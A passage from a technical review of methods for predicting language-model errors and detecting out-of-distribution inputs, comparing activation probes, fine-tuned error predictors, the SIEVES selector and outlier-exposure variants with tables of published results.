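*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) summarizes this work as finding that such estimates became better calibrated as models became more capable, and that models seemed to be best at judging their own answers. Kapoor and colleagues disputed both findings for the open models they tested, and argued for training on graded answers.

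The two main ways to predict a model's errors both start with a set of questions that the model has answered, with each answer graded z = 1 if right and z = 0 if wrong.

A probe leaves the language model alone and reads its hidden activations. The model processes text as a series of tokens through a stack of layers, and at each layer and token it computes a vector of a few thousand numbers, h. A linear probe turns one such vector into a probability of being right,

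p = σ(w·h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses w and b to minimise the usual cross-entropy loss, −z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p), averaged over the graded answers. The developer also has to choose the layer and the token. Many probes replace the linear formula with a small neural network.

Fine-tuning changes the features themselves. Kapoor and colleagues added LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights, to the language model. They gave it the question and the proposed answer, and trained it to output one token for "right" or another for "wrong". They also penalised predictions that strayed far from the original model's. This penalty reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 29.9% to 10.8%. The AUROC for errors rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%, so the penalty mostly corrected the probabilities and barely changed the ranking of answers.

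Kapoor and colleagues trained on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 benchmark datasets. They tested on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, both in its usual multiple-choice form and in a version where the model writes out the answer. A probe on frozen activations beat the untrained scores on multiple choice but not on written answers, where fine-tuning did better. They report that 1,000 graded answers are enough to outperform the untrained scores, and that the trained estimates carry over to new question types and tasks.

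That is the most optimistic claim in this literature for a small graded set. Part of it, that frozen activations are typically insufficient, is based on probes that read only the model's last layer. In later experiments, the last layer turned out to be a poor choice for shifted data.

### Probes on datasets they were not trained on

Probes are good at finding errors on the dataset they were trained on. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied four language models and ten datasets and found that the signal is strongest at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors, both for probes at these tokens and for the best untrained score in their main comparison.

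| Dataset | Mistral 7B, best untrained score | Mistral 7B, probe | Llama 3 8B, best untrained score | Llama 3 8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 75% | 85% | 79% | 83% |
| Winobias (whom a pronoun refers to) | 59% | 92% | 63% | 93% |
| Math | 71% | 92% | 89% | 95% |

The advantage mostly disappeared across datasets. Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred only between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. On tasks that require other skills, probes did no better than scores computed from the model's output probabilities, and sometimes did worse.

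Two later studies also found that detectors transfer poorly. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) looked for individual neurons whose activity correlates with hallucinations, meaning false or invented content. Detectors built on these neurons had an AUROC of 78.3% within a domain of knowledge and 56.3% across six domains. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that both linear probes and more elaborate detectors were nearly random outside their training data, for example when trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth. RAGTruth is a collection of answers marked for claims that the supplied text doesn't support.

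Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test, training over 2,000 probes for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They kept the number of training examples at 1,800 and varied where the examples came from. Three of the six test datasets call for short answers to questions. The other three call for long texts, which are summaries of news articles in two datasets and answers to biomedical questions in the third. They used an automatic measure called AlignScore to score each output's factual agreement with a reference text, rather than marking it right or wrong.

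Their measure of ranking quality, the prediction-rejection ratio, compares a confidence score with a random and a perfect ordering. In terms of the area A under the risk-coverage curve, it is

(A_random − A) / (A_random − A_perfect),

so that 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and a negative value is worse than chance. The model's own confidence on the ten invented questions in the first section would score 0.40. The next table gives the results for one of the best probes, a small network called SAPLMA that reads a middle layer's activations, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

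| Training data for the probe | Llama 3.1 8B, short answers | Gemma 2 9B, short answers | Llama 3.1 8B, long texts | Gemma 2 9B, long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training set | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| A range of other datasets, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
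| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| No probe: the answer's own probability | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

To predict errors in short answers, a developer with 1,800 graded answers from other datasets would do better to ignore them and use the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Stacey and colleagues compared eleven trained methods on shifted data. Only one ever beat this untrained score, by 0.59 to 0.57 on one of the two models, and it uses the untrained score as a component. Training could add little anyway, since even a probe trained on the test dataset scored only 0.06 above the untrained score on Llama and 0.06 below it on Gemma.

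On long texts, however, the untrained score is useless. Kapoor and colleagues explain that output probabilities fail on free-form answers because the same content can be worded in many ways, which split the probability between them. A low probability may therefore mean only that the model could have worded the answer differently. Probes trained on the test dataset find some errors in long texts. On other datasets they perform almost at chance, though in most cases still slightly better than the untrained score.

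Whether a probe appears to transfer therefore depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. In a study with long answers the baseline is weak, and a modest probe will beat it. Stacey and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that 46% of the papers omitted a strong untrained baseline and 54% tested only one type of shift. No two papers used the same combination of shifted datasets.

The results for short answers are the reverse of those from 2020, when the error predictor beat the model's own confidence in all 20 pairs. I can think of no single cause, but two differences matter. Stacey and colleagues test on one dataset at a time, so a probe's score doesn't improve when it ranks answers from a hard dataset below answers from an easy one, which seems to be most of what the 2020 predictor did. A probe also takes thousands of numbers as input, while the forest took seven, so it has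 far more room to learn peculiarities of the training data.

A third possible difference, whether the inputs include an untrained score, turns out to be less important. The forest could rely on BERT's probabilities, which were among its inputs, while an ordinary probe's inputs do not include the untrained score. Stacey and colleagues also tested a method that adds this score to a probe's inputs. On short answers from Llama, the method scored 0.60 when trained on the test dataset but between 0.05 and 0.30 on shifted data, well below the 0.57 that the untrained score achieved alone.

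Their remedy, hybrid back-off, adjusts case by case how far to trust the probe. It measures how far a test example lies from the probe's training examples and gives more weight to the untrained score as the distance grows. In this report's terms, it uses an OOD detector to decide when to ignore the error predictor. On Llama's short answers, it scores 0.61 after training on a range of other datasets and 0.57 under the larger shifts, the same as the untrained score. It prevents most of the harm, but it improves results only under shifts close to the training data, and on Gemma there is a small loss even then. For long texts, it backs off to a score that is no better than chance.

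### More datasets, more examples and better choices

Every probe was trained on 1,800 examples, so the table also shows the effect of drawing the same number of examples from more datasets. For short answers, going from one other question-answering dataset to a range of datasets raised the score from 0.26 to 0.46 on Llama and from 0.11 to 0.35 on Gemma. Of the language-model experiments here, this comparison comes closest to measuring what further known shifts contribute. More examples do not seem to substitute for more datasets, since Stacey and colleagues report similar findings after doubling and quadrupling the training set in some of the experiments.

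This comparison confounds variety with similarity, because a wider range of training datasets is more likely to include one that resembles the test data. Among probes trained only on the other task, where no training dataset can closely resemble the test data, those trained on several datasets still outperform those trained on one, but by a smaller margin (0.35 to 0.32 on Llama and 0.30 to 0.21 on Gemma).

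On both models, a probe trained on several summarisation datasets ranked short answers to questions better than a probe trained on a single other question-answering dataset. This fits poorly with the view that transfer depends on similar skills, since variety in the training data seems to have mattered more than a shared task. I would treat the result with caution because it is an average over three test datasets, and probes that read the model's attention patterns instead of its hidden activations mostly show the opposite.

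Variety may also have helped Kapoor and colleagues succeed with 1,000 graded answers, which came from 16 datasets. A developer who can grade only 1,000 answers should probably spread them over as many kinds of question as possible. The developer in this report's main example, by contrast, has two thousand questions of one kind.

Stacey and colleagues also found that several design choices matter little on the training distribution but a lot elsewhere. Averaged over both models and a smaller group of datasets, a last-layer probe scored 0.52 on the dataset it was trained for, and a middle-layer probe scored 0.58. When the probes were trained on a different task, the scores fell to −0.05 and 0.25. Similarly, a probe on the answer's final token scored 0.57 on the dataset it was trained for, against 0.58 for a probe on the average of all the answer's tokens, but the scores fell to 0.09 and 0.25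 on a different task. A developer who picks the layer and token by their score on held-out examples of the training data would see almost no sign of these larger differences.

Results also depend on how answers are graded. After training on several datasets from a different task, the middle-layer probe on Llama kept 71% of its score when Stacey and colleagues had another language model judge the short answers, and 56% when they used AlignScore. Papers using similar probes may therefore disagree partly because they grade answers differently. For long texts, a probe trained on the judge's grades and tested against AlignScore did no better than chance even on the dataset it was trained on, so the two graders can hardly have been measuring the same property.

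### A general signal of error or features of one task

If language models had one internal feature that meant "this is wrong", a probe trained on any task should work on all the others. There is some support for a simple feature. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared matched pairs of examples across three models and three datasets. Most of the signal was a shift in the average activation for hallucinated content along one direction. Logistic regression on the full activations reached an AUROC of 95.2%, but detection fell to chance when they removed that direction.

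But even if hallucination corresponds to a single direction within each dataset, that direction may differ between datasets. Suppose a linear probe has learned weights w from an old dataset, and hallucination displaces the activations by a vector d in a new one. The displacement changes the probe's score by w·d. If w and d are at right angles, right and wrong answers get the same average score, and the probe is useless however strong the signal is. If w·d has the wrong sign, the probe tends to rate wrong answers as more likely to be correct than right ones. Something like this may explain why several of Stacey and colleagues' probes scored well below zero, down to −0.36.

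Stacey and colleagues found evidence for such a change. They projected Llama's activations on TriviaQA onto the two dimensions that best predicted correctness in the probe's training data. Good and bad answers were partly separate when the training data came from TriviaQA, overlapped more when the data came from other datasets, and were hardly distinguishable when it came from another task. Yet a new linear probe trained on each dataset could still find that dataset's errors, which suggests that the activations still contained information about correctness but that the relation between the two had changed.

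This agrees with Orgad and colleagues' conclusion that language models encode several distinct notions of truth. But most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Larger models, which Stacey and colleagues did not test, might represent error more uniformly. Better features might also improve transfer. *ICR Probe* (2025) tracks how activations change from layer to layer instead of reading them at one layer, and claims better transfer between datasets than two earlier probes, including SAPLMA.

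How well an error predictor transfers between models depends on whether it is applied to another model's activations or only to another model's text. *CHORD* (2026) reports a pilot in which detectors trained on one model's activations were nearly random on another's, although the vectors had the same length. This is unsurprising, because nothing in training makes the same position in the vector represent the same thing in both models. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), the probe was still applied to the model it was trained on, but that model processed text written by a different one. The area under the curve was then typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the model's own text. Kapoor and colleagues likewise found that models can learn to judge other models' answers. Much of the information these error predictors use must therefore be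 present in the question and answer, rather than available only inside the model that wrote the answer.

### Checking the evidence for an answer

If the useful signal is in the text, it may help to have the error predictor check the answer against a source. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does this by having an observer model read a source text and an answer, then probing the observer's activations for whether the text supports the answer. The probes scored between 0.837 and 0.943 when transferred to question answering from HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinations. These scores are good compared with the near-random ones above, perhaps because comparing an answer with a passage is a similar task on any dataset. However, the evidence comes from few benchmarks, and the threshold did not transfer as well as the ranking.

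Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, applied the idea to questions about images. The answering model can zoom in, and it returns the cropped parts of the image with its reasoning and answer. A smaller model, the selector, sees all of this and gives three scores between 0 and 1:

- whether the answer is correct;
- whether the crops contain the relevant part of the image, which counts as true in training if they cover at least 75% of the area that an annotator marked;
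- whether the answer fits what the crops show, as judged in training by another vision-language model.

The training loss is a sum of three cross-entropy terms with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the selector uses the same weights to combine its scores into one confidence. Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the selector on answers by one model, Pixel-Reasoner, to questions from two datasets, one of high-resolution photographs and one of financial documents. They tested it on five other benchmarks, including questions blind people asked about their own photos and questions people wrote to defeat AI models. They also used it, without further training, on answers by OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

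The next table shows their coverage results, averaged over the five benchmarks and over seven permitted error rates from 1% to 30%. The untrained score comes from asking an existing vision-language model whether the answer is right. The correctness-only selector is SIEVES trained only on right and wrong marks.

| Answering model | Untrained score | Correctness-only selector | SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|
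| Pixel-Reasoner | 16.9% | 24.1% | 27.0% |
| o3 | 31.4% | 35.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4% | 49.5% | 53.4% |

Here an error predictor trained only on correctness did transfer to unseen datasets and even to unseen models. The weak baseline is probably part of the reason. For Pixel-Reasoner, Rodriguez and Rohrbach also tried using the probability of the model's final message, which contains free-form reasoning followed by an answer, and that score averages only 16.0%. The selector is also a language model that can look at the image, so it has a better chance of recognizing a wrong answer by judging the answer itself than a probe on another model's activations does.

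Training a selector on correctness alone could still make results worse. On V\* Bench, a test of finding small details in large images, with Gemini 3 Pro supplying the answers, the system could answer 93.5% of questions at a 5% error rate when an untrained model acted as the selector. That fell to 40.7% with the selector trained only on correctness, and rose to 95.0% with SIEVES. Rodriguez and Rohrbach suggest that a selector can learn how one model words its confidence, which differs from how another does, but can check an image crop the same way whichever model chose it.

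On held-out photographs from one of the training datasets, the extra labels made almost no difference. Average coverage was 26.7% with correctness alone and 26.6% with all three scores. On the five unseen benchmarks, the extra labels raised average coverage by 2.9 points. As with the choice of layer in a probe, this benefit showed up only in tests on other datasets. Almost all of it came from the second score, since a version without the third had the same average coverage on the unseen benchmarks.

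Rodriguez and Rohrbach also fixed a threshold on the held-out photographs and applied it unchanged to o3's answers on all five benchmarks, as a developer facing an unseen shift would have to do. With one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for an abstention, SIEVES earned 12.2 points per 100 questions, against 6.6 for the correctness-only selector. Coverage at strict error rates remains low on the harder benchmarks. On the questions from blind users, a system allowed a 20% error rate could answer only 8 to 12% of them, depending on the answering model.

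## Outlier exposure: many varied outliers instead of a few known ones

Unlike the error predictors described so far, outlier exposure does not need graded answers. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it in 2018, noting that developers can rarely foresee which outliers a model will meet but can easily download enormous amounts of varied images and text. They trained classifiers to be unconfident on a large set of such data, expecting the classifiers to be unconfident on other outliers too.

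### The objective

Training minimises the sum of two losses,

E_source[−log f_y(x)] + λ·E_outliers[H(U; f(x))],

where f_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y. The first term is the ordinary loss for classifying source data. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U, which gives every class the same probability, and the classifier's output on an outlier. With k classes it is

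H(U; f(x)) = −(1/k)·Σ_c log f_c(x).

The constant λ sets the weight of the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

Suppose a classifier has only the classes cat, dog and truck, and one of the outliers is a picture of a school bus. The table gives the loss on that picture for four possible outputs.

| Truck | Cat | Dog | Loss on the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.08 |
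| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.16 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

The loss is lowest, at ln 3 or 1.10, when the classifier gives all three classes equal probability. Its derivative with respect to a class's raw score is that class's probability minus 1/3. If the classifier gives the bus a 0.90 probability of being a truck, training lowers the truck score by 0.57 times the step size, or 0.28 times once λ is included. A real truck that also gets 0.90 raises the truck score by only 0.10 times the step size. The misclassified bus therefore changes the score almost three times as much as the well-classified truck, and if the network represents the two similarly, both updates act on the same weights.

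### The results of 2018

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on each source dataset and then fine-tuned a copy with the objective above, usually for ten passes through the source data. They tested each image classifier on eight or nine kinds of outliers not used in training. They still scored each input by its maximum softmax probability. False positives in the table are source images wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of the outliers.

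| Source | Outliers used in training | False positives, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 80 Million Tiny Images | 6.3% → 0.1% | 98.0% → 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 80 Million Tiny Images | 34.9% → 9.5% | 89.3% → 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (the same format, 100 other classes) | 80 Million Tiny Images | 62.7% → 38.5% | 73.1% → 87.9% |
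| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | ImageNet-22K | 66.3% → 14.0% | 64.9% → 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 63.5% → 28.2% | 66.5% → 90.6% |

Hendrycks and colleagues took image outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, and ImageNet-22K, which has photographs of about 22,000 kinds of things. They removed images that also appear in the CIFAR datasets from Tiny Images, and images in the 1,000-class version of ImageNet from ImageNet-22K. For text, they used sentences from Wikipedia as outliers. On a film review classifier, the false positive rate at 90% detection fell from 74.9% to 27.3%.

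Outlier exposure also worked on models that are not classifiers. A density model estimates how probable an image is. One trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC for detecting the house-number images was 15.8%, far below the 50% expected by chance. Outlier exposure raised it to 75.8%.

These are strong results for a method that needs no foresight, but the averages hide large differences between kinds of outliers.

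| Source | Test outliers | False positives, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random noise (Gaussian) | 14.4% → 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5% → 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | random noise (Gaussian) | 54.3% → 12.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 69.3% → 42.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9% → 62.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | 67.3% → 11.6% |
| Places365 | ImageNet | 86.3% → 65.3% |
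| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 87.3% → 87.5% |

Three of the eight test sets for CIFAR-100 consist of artificial noise or shapes. On the five sets of real photographs, the average false-positive rate fell from 70% to 53%, a smaller drop than the average across all eight. When the test outliers were new classes in the same style as the source data, the classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Places365 barely improved. The Tiny ImageNet classifier improved a great deal on such outliers, but its training and test outliers both came from ImageNet, though they shared no classes.

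### Which outliers teach something general

The failures in these experiments are instructive for a developer who has examples of only one shift. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to source images, the classifier quickly memorized the noise and detected other outliers no better than before. Synthetic images did little better. The researchers compared outlier exposure with an earlier method that trains a generative network alongside the classifier to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the false-positive rate was 32.3% without any outliers, 37.3% with the synthetic ones and 11.8% with real ones.

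Real images can also be ineffective outliers. Using CIFAR-10 as the outlier set for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved on the baseline, although CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues report that 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images worked almost as well as the much larger number they normally used. This contrast is the paper's best evidence that variety matters more than quantity.

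They also varied the number of outlier classes, training a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. They measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, averaged over thresholds. A random score would get about 17%, because the tests had one outlier for every five source images.

| Outliers used in training | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 59.2% |
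| 10 classes of CIFAR-100 | 78.5% |
| 30 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 classes | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images (main experiment) | 90.5% |

Adding classes beyond 50 barely helped. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as evidence that diversity matters more than size, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of two sets of 50,000. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so going from 10 classes to 30 also triples the number of images unless the experiment keeps the total fixed.

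The table also shows that ten classes can be enough for a large gain, which is hard to reconcile with the failure of CIFAR-10's ten classes as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Perhaps a classifier trained on a hundred varied classes already has features for so many things that it learns little from ten more about what lies outside its training distribution. Hendrycks and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

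In the text experiments, detection improved a lot when Hendrycks and colleagues made the Wikipedia sentences more like the source texts. Otherwise, a network may satisfy the objective by using a trivial difference between the two collections, such as formatting, without learning anything useful. But when they gave the hardest outliers more weight, the classifier got better at detecting the hardest anomalies and slightly worse at detecting plain noise. Training only on difficult cases apparently does not teach a model to recognize easy ones.

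According to the paper, the outliers used in training need not resemble the ones that appear in use. Exposing the house-number classifier to photographs of ordinary scenes and objects reduced its false positive rate on emojis from 11.4% to 0.3%. However, this was an easy test, because the AUROC for emojis was already 96.4% before exposure.

This recipe is still used for text. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes C4, a large collection of web text, as a typical stand-in for unknown outliers, because developers can hardly find training data that fully represents what a model will meet. It also says that a detector should adapt to the number of outliers available.

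### An unfamiliar input that the model gets right

Outlier exposure and an error predictor both use data from outside the source to correct overconfidence, but they differ in almost every other respect.

| | Outlier exposure | Error predictor trained on a known shift |
|---|---|---|
| Data from outside the source | tens of thousands of varied inputs or more, unrelated to the task | a few thousand inputs from one foreseen shift |
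| Labels | none for the outliers | whether each of the model's answers is right |
| What training changes | the main model | a second model only |
| Target for an unfamiliar input | equal probabilities for all classes | high confidence if the answer is right, low if it is wrong |
| Goal | telling outliers from source inputs | telling wrong answers from right ones |

Under semantic shift, the two targets for an unfamiliar input agree because every answer is wrong. They conflict when, for example, the classifier correctly labels a blurred photograph of a truck with a probability of 0.90. In an error predictor's training on blurred photographs, this answer would be marked as correct, so the predictor's loss would be lowest at a confidence of 1. If the same photograph were in the outlier set, the classifier's loss on it would be 2.03 and would fall until the probability of "truck" dropped to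 one third.

If a classifier learns from outliers to be unsure about anything unfamiliar, it will also be unsure about blurred trucks, even if developers leave them out of the outlier set. A system that abstains at low confidence would then withhold correct answers. An error predictor may also give correct answers low scores, as the one for questions partly did when passages were long, but its training at least penalises this.

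Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure can lower accuracy as well as confidence. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 alone and another on CIFAR-10 with outliers from 597 classes of Tiny ImageNet. They tested both on covariate shifts, which included photographs of the same kinds of things from other collections and CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption, such as blur, snow and fog. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these tests by over 10%. Lower confidence alone would not change a prediction, so exposure must have changed which class the network ranked first for some images.

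There is less agreement about the loss of accuracy on source data. Li and colleagues report a significant loss there as well. In the 2018 experiments, fine-tuning with outliers raised the CIFAR-10 error rate only from 5.16% to 5.27%, and training with outliers from the start reduced it to 4.26%. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen λ so that the effect on accuracy would be negligible. In a recent benchmark discussed below, the loss was about half a point on three source datasets. A small loss on source data is reassuring only for a system that receives no other data, since Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure accuracy under covariate shift.

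A developer could avoid the loss of accuracy by using the original model for answers and the copy trained with outlier exposure only for confidence scores. This doubles the computation, and some correct answers would still get low scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that outlier exposure makes confidence more accurate. In a test with equal numbers of source images and outliers, it reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's calibration error from 19.4% to 9.3%. The test counts every prediction on an outlier as wrong, which is correct for semantic shift. On blurred trucks, the same low confidence would understate the classifier's accuracy.

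The two approaches can be combined. One of the detectors in the 2018 paper has a separate branch that estimates the network's confidence, which makes it similar to an error predictor. On Tiny ImageNet, outlier exposure reduced the branch's false-positive rate for OOD detection from 66.9%, when trained only on source data, to 20.1%. The paper does not report whether the branch also became better at spotting the classifier's mistakes on source images.

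### Smaller gains on larger benchmarks

Most of the early successes were on images of 32 by 32 pixels. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* repeated them and then tested outlier exposure on full-size photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the source, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC over six outlier datasets from 93.4% to 98.6%. The tests on full-size photographs used a bigger network and took outliers from either Places, a set of scene images, or YFCC15M, a set of 15 million Flickr photographs. The detection score was the network's highest output before the softmax. The table gives AUROCs for easy and hard new classes separately.

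| What the detector had to find | No outliers in training | Places | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes (easy / hard) | 80.3% / 75.1% | 82.4% / 75.6% | 79.4% / 72.6% |
| New species of bird | 88.3% / 79.3% | 79.2% / 73.8% | 75.2% / 70.3% |
| New models of car | 94.0% / 82.2% | 91.0% / 78.7% | 84.0% / 71.3% |
| New models of aircraft | 90.7% / 82.6% | 88.4% / 79.2% | 74.2% / 66.6% |
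| Corrupted photographs | 67.9% | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| Artistic pictures of known classes | 86.7% | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| Average of the ten figures | 82.7% | 79.1% | 74.0% |

Exposure to scenes helped slightly with new ImageNet classes and did harm everywhere else. Exposure to YFCC15M did harm in every test. (The two rows for covariate shift are less of a worry, because a classifier that treats a painting of a dog like a photograph of one is working as it should.)

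The paper attributes the contrast between small and large benchmarks to the overlap between the auxiliary images and the test outliers. The two produced similar activations in the network in the CIFAR tests, but were less alike in the larger tests. On this account, a varied outlier set helps because some of its images resemble the outliers that appear at test time, and such a set is much harder to collect for a classifier with a thousand detailed classes.

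The YFCC15M result also suggests that size and variety are not enough. Millions of photographs taken by the public will include many birds, cars and aircraft, and unless somebody removes them, the classifier learns to be unsure about its own classes. This may explain some of the damage, though the paper does not give this reason.

*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. Near outliers resemble the source in content, and far outliers differ more. The table gives AUROCs, and its last column covers a modified version of outlier exposure, explained below.

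| Source | Test outliers | No outliers in training | Outlier exposure | Modified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.3% | 84.5% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.1% | 88.2% | 89.2% |

The gains on the CIFAR datasets remain large, but part of the near test is not a true hold-out. The training outliers came from Tiny ImageNet, and so did one of the two near test sets, though with different classes. The far results do not have this problem, and on CIFAR-100 the far gain is less than half the near gain.

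For ImageNet-200, a source with 200 ImageNet classes, the training outliers were the other 800 ImageNet classes. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that auxiliary outliers usually come from a different dataset than the source, so a model tends to learn the difference between the two datasets, which makes its performance in an unknown domain unreliable. Taking both from ImageNet removes this possible shortcut, because the network has to distinguish the classes themselves. With these outliers, the network gained about one point on near outliers and lost two on far ones, perhaps because none of its training outliers differed in style from the source.

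Li and colleagues report a similar gap in coverage in their CIFAR-10 experiments, where outlier exposure improved detection on most semantic-shift datasets but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They attribute the MNIST result to how much digits differ from natural photographs.

Wan and colleagues nevertheless argue that outlier exposure is the most effective family of detection methods, which their results support on CIFAR but not on ImageNet-200. On ImageNet-200, T2FNorm, which changes how the network trains but uses no outliers, has an average AUROC of 88.1%, compared with 86.4% for ordinary outlier exposure and 87.4% for their modified version. When the source has many classes, a developer should therefore try methods that use no outliers before collecting any.

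### Stretching the outlier set and softening its labels

Several groups have accepted that no outlier set will be representative and have tried to get more out of the one they have. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DivOE, a method that alters some of the outliers during training to make them harder.

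1. From each batch of outliers, the program picks a fixed share to alter, for example half.
2. It changes the pixels of each chosen image in small steps, always in the direction that increases the outlier loss. In the earlier example, it alters the picture of the school bus until the classifier is even surer that it shows a truck.
3. After each step, it keeps the image within a set distance ε of the original.
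4. It trains the classifier to be unconfident on both the altered and the unaltered outliers.

The next table gives the share of outliers that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of source images, so its figures are not comparable with the 2018 false-positive rates.

| Source | No outliers in training | Outlier exposure | DivOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.2% | 13.8% | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.7% | 27.7% | 24.8% |
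| ImageNet | 75.2% | 61.9% | 60.1% |

Extending the outlier set with altered versions of its images adds two or three points to what the original outliers achieve. It cannot add much more, because the altered images stay close to the originals. For example, changing the pixels in a picture of a school bus, for any number of steps, will not produce a kind of object that was missing from the set.

The paper's ablations agree with those of 2018. When Zhu and colleagues divided auxiliary outliers into five groups by diversity, the most diverse group gave the best detection. Altering every outlier in a batch could make detection worse, just as giving more weight to hard outliers had made noise harder to detect. NTOM and POEM, which select the most informative outliers, did worse than ordinary exposure on CIFAR-10, at about 17.8% each, and only slightly better on CIFAR-100.

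The models in the ImageNet row differ in more than their exposure to outliers. The baseline classifier had an accuracy of 68.7% and accepted 75.2% of outliers, while the one with outlier exposure had an accuracy of 75.9% and accepted 61.9%. But VOS, a method that makes its own outliers from source data, reached an accuracy of 76.2% and still accepted 74.0%. Most of the drop from 75.2% to 61.9% therefore probably comes from the real outliers, which disagrees with the poor ImageNet results above. The outliers here came from a 21,000-class version of ImageNet, which may be a better match than scenes or Flickr photographs.

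Wan and colleagues, from whom the school bus comes, instead blame the labels. A school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat, but the uniform target treats the two classes alike. They argue that this discards useful information and reduces the separation between source images and outliers. Their modified version replaces the uniform target with the classifier's own output, flattened by a temperature T:

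q_T = softmax(z / T),

where z stands for the raw scores. With T = 4, an output of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 becomes a target of 0.51, 0.25 and 0.25, so the classifier learns to be much less sure but still to prefer "truck". The program learns T during training, within a range from 1 to 10, and a further term in the loss keeps the flattened target close to uniform.

This helps most with far outliers on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC rises from 81.4% to 86.0%. On ImageNet-200, ordinary exposure lowers source accuracy from 86.4% to 85.8%, and the new labels bring it back to 86.5%. But on far outliers, the modified version still does worse than a classifier trained without outliers.

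Whether a fix looks successful can also depend on the measure. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes a variant called RecOE and tests it with 100 ImageNet classes as the source and 800 others as outliers. Compared with ordinary exposure, the false-positive rate improved from 69.2% to 63.6% and source accuracy from 77.3% to 78.9%, but the AUROC fell from 85.8% to 80.8%. The paper concludes that RecOE does not depend on a very diverse outlier set. That holds at the one strict threshold used for the false-positive rate, but not for the AUROC, which measures ranking over all thresholds.

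Developers can also give outliers a class of their own, so that the school bus gets the label "none of these". Hendrycks and colleagues tried this and found it less effective than equal probabilities. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases, calls this a demanding option that assumes the developer already knows and has labelled the outliers. Li and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the outlier class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

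*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) reports a better result. It trains a detector to find synthetic outliers in traffic scenes as an extra object class, and that class transferred to real unknown objects. This may be an easier setting than Li and colleagues' test, because an unknown object on a road at least appears in a familiar kind of scene, whereas cups and skyscrapers are only two kinds of outlier and neither resembles a hamster.

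## How few outliers are enough

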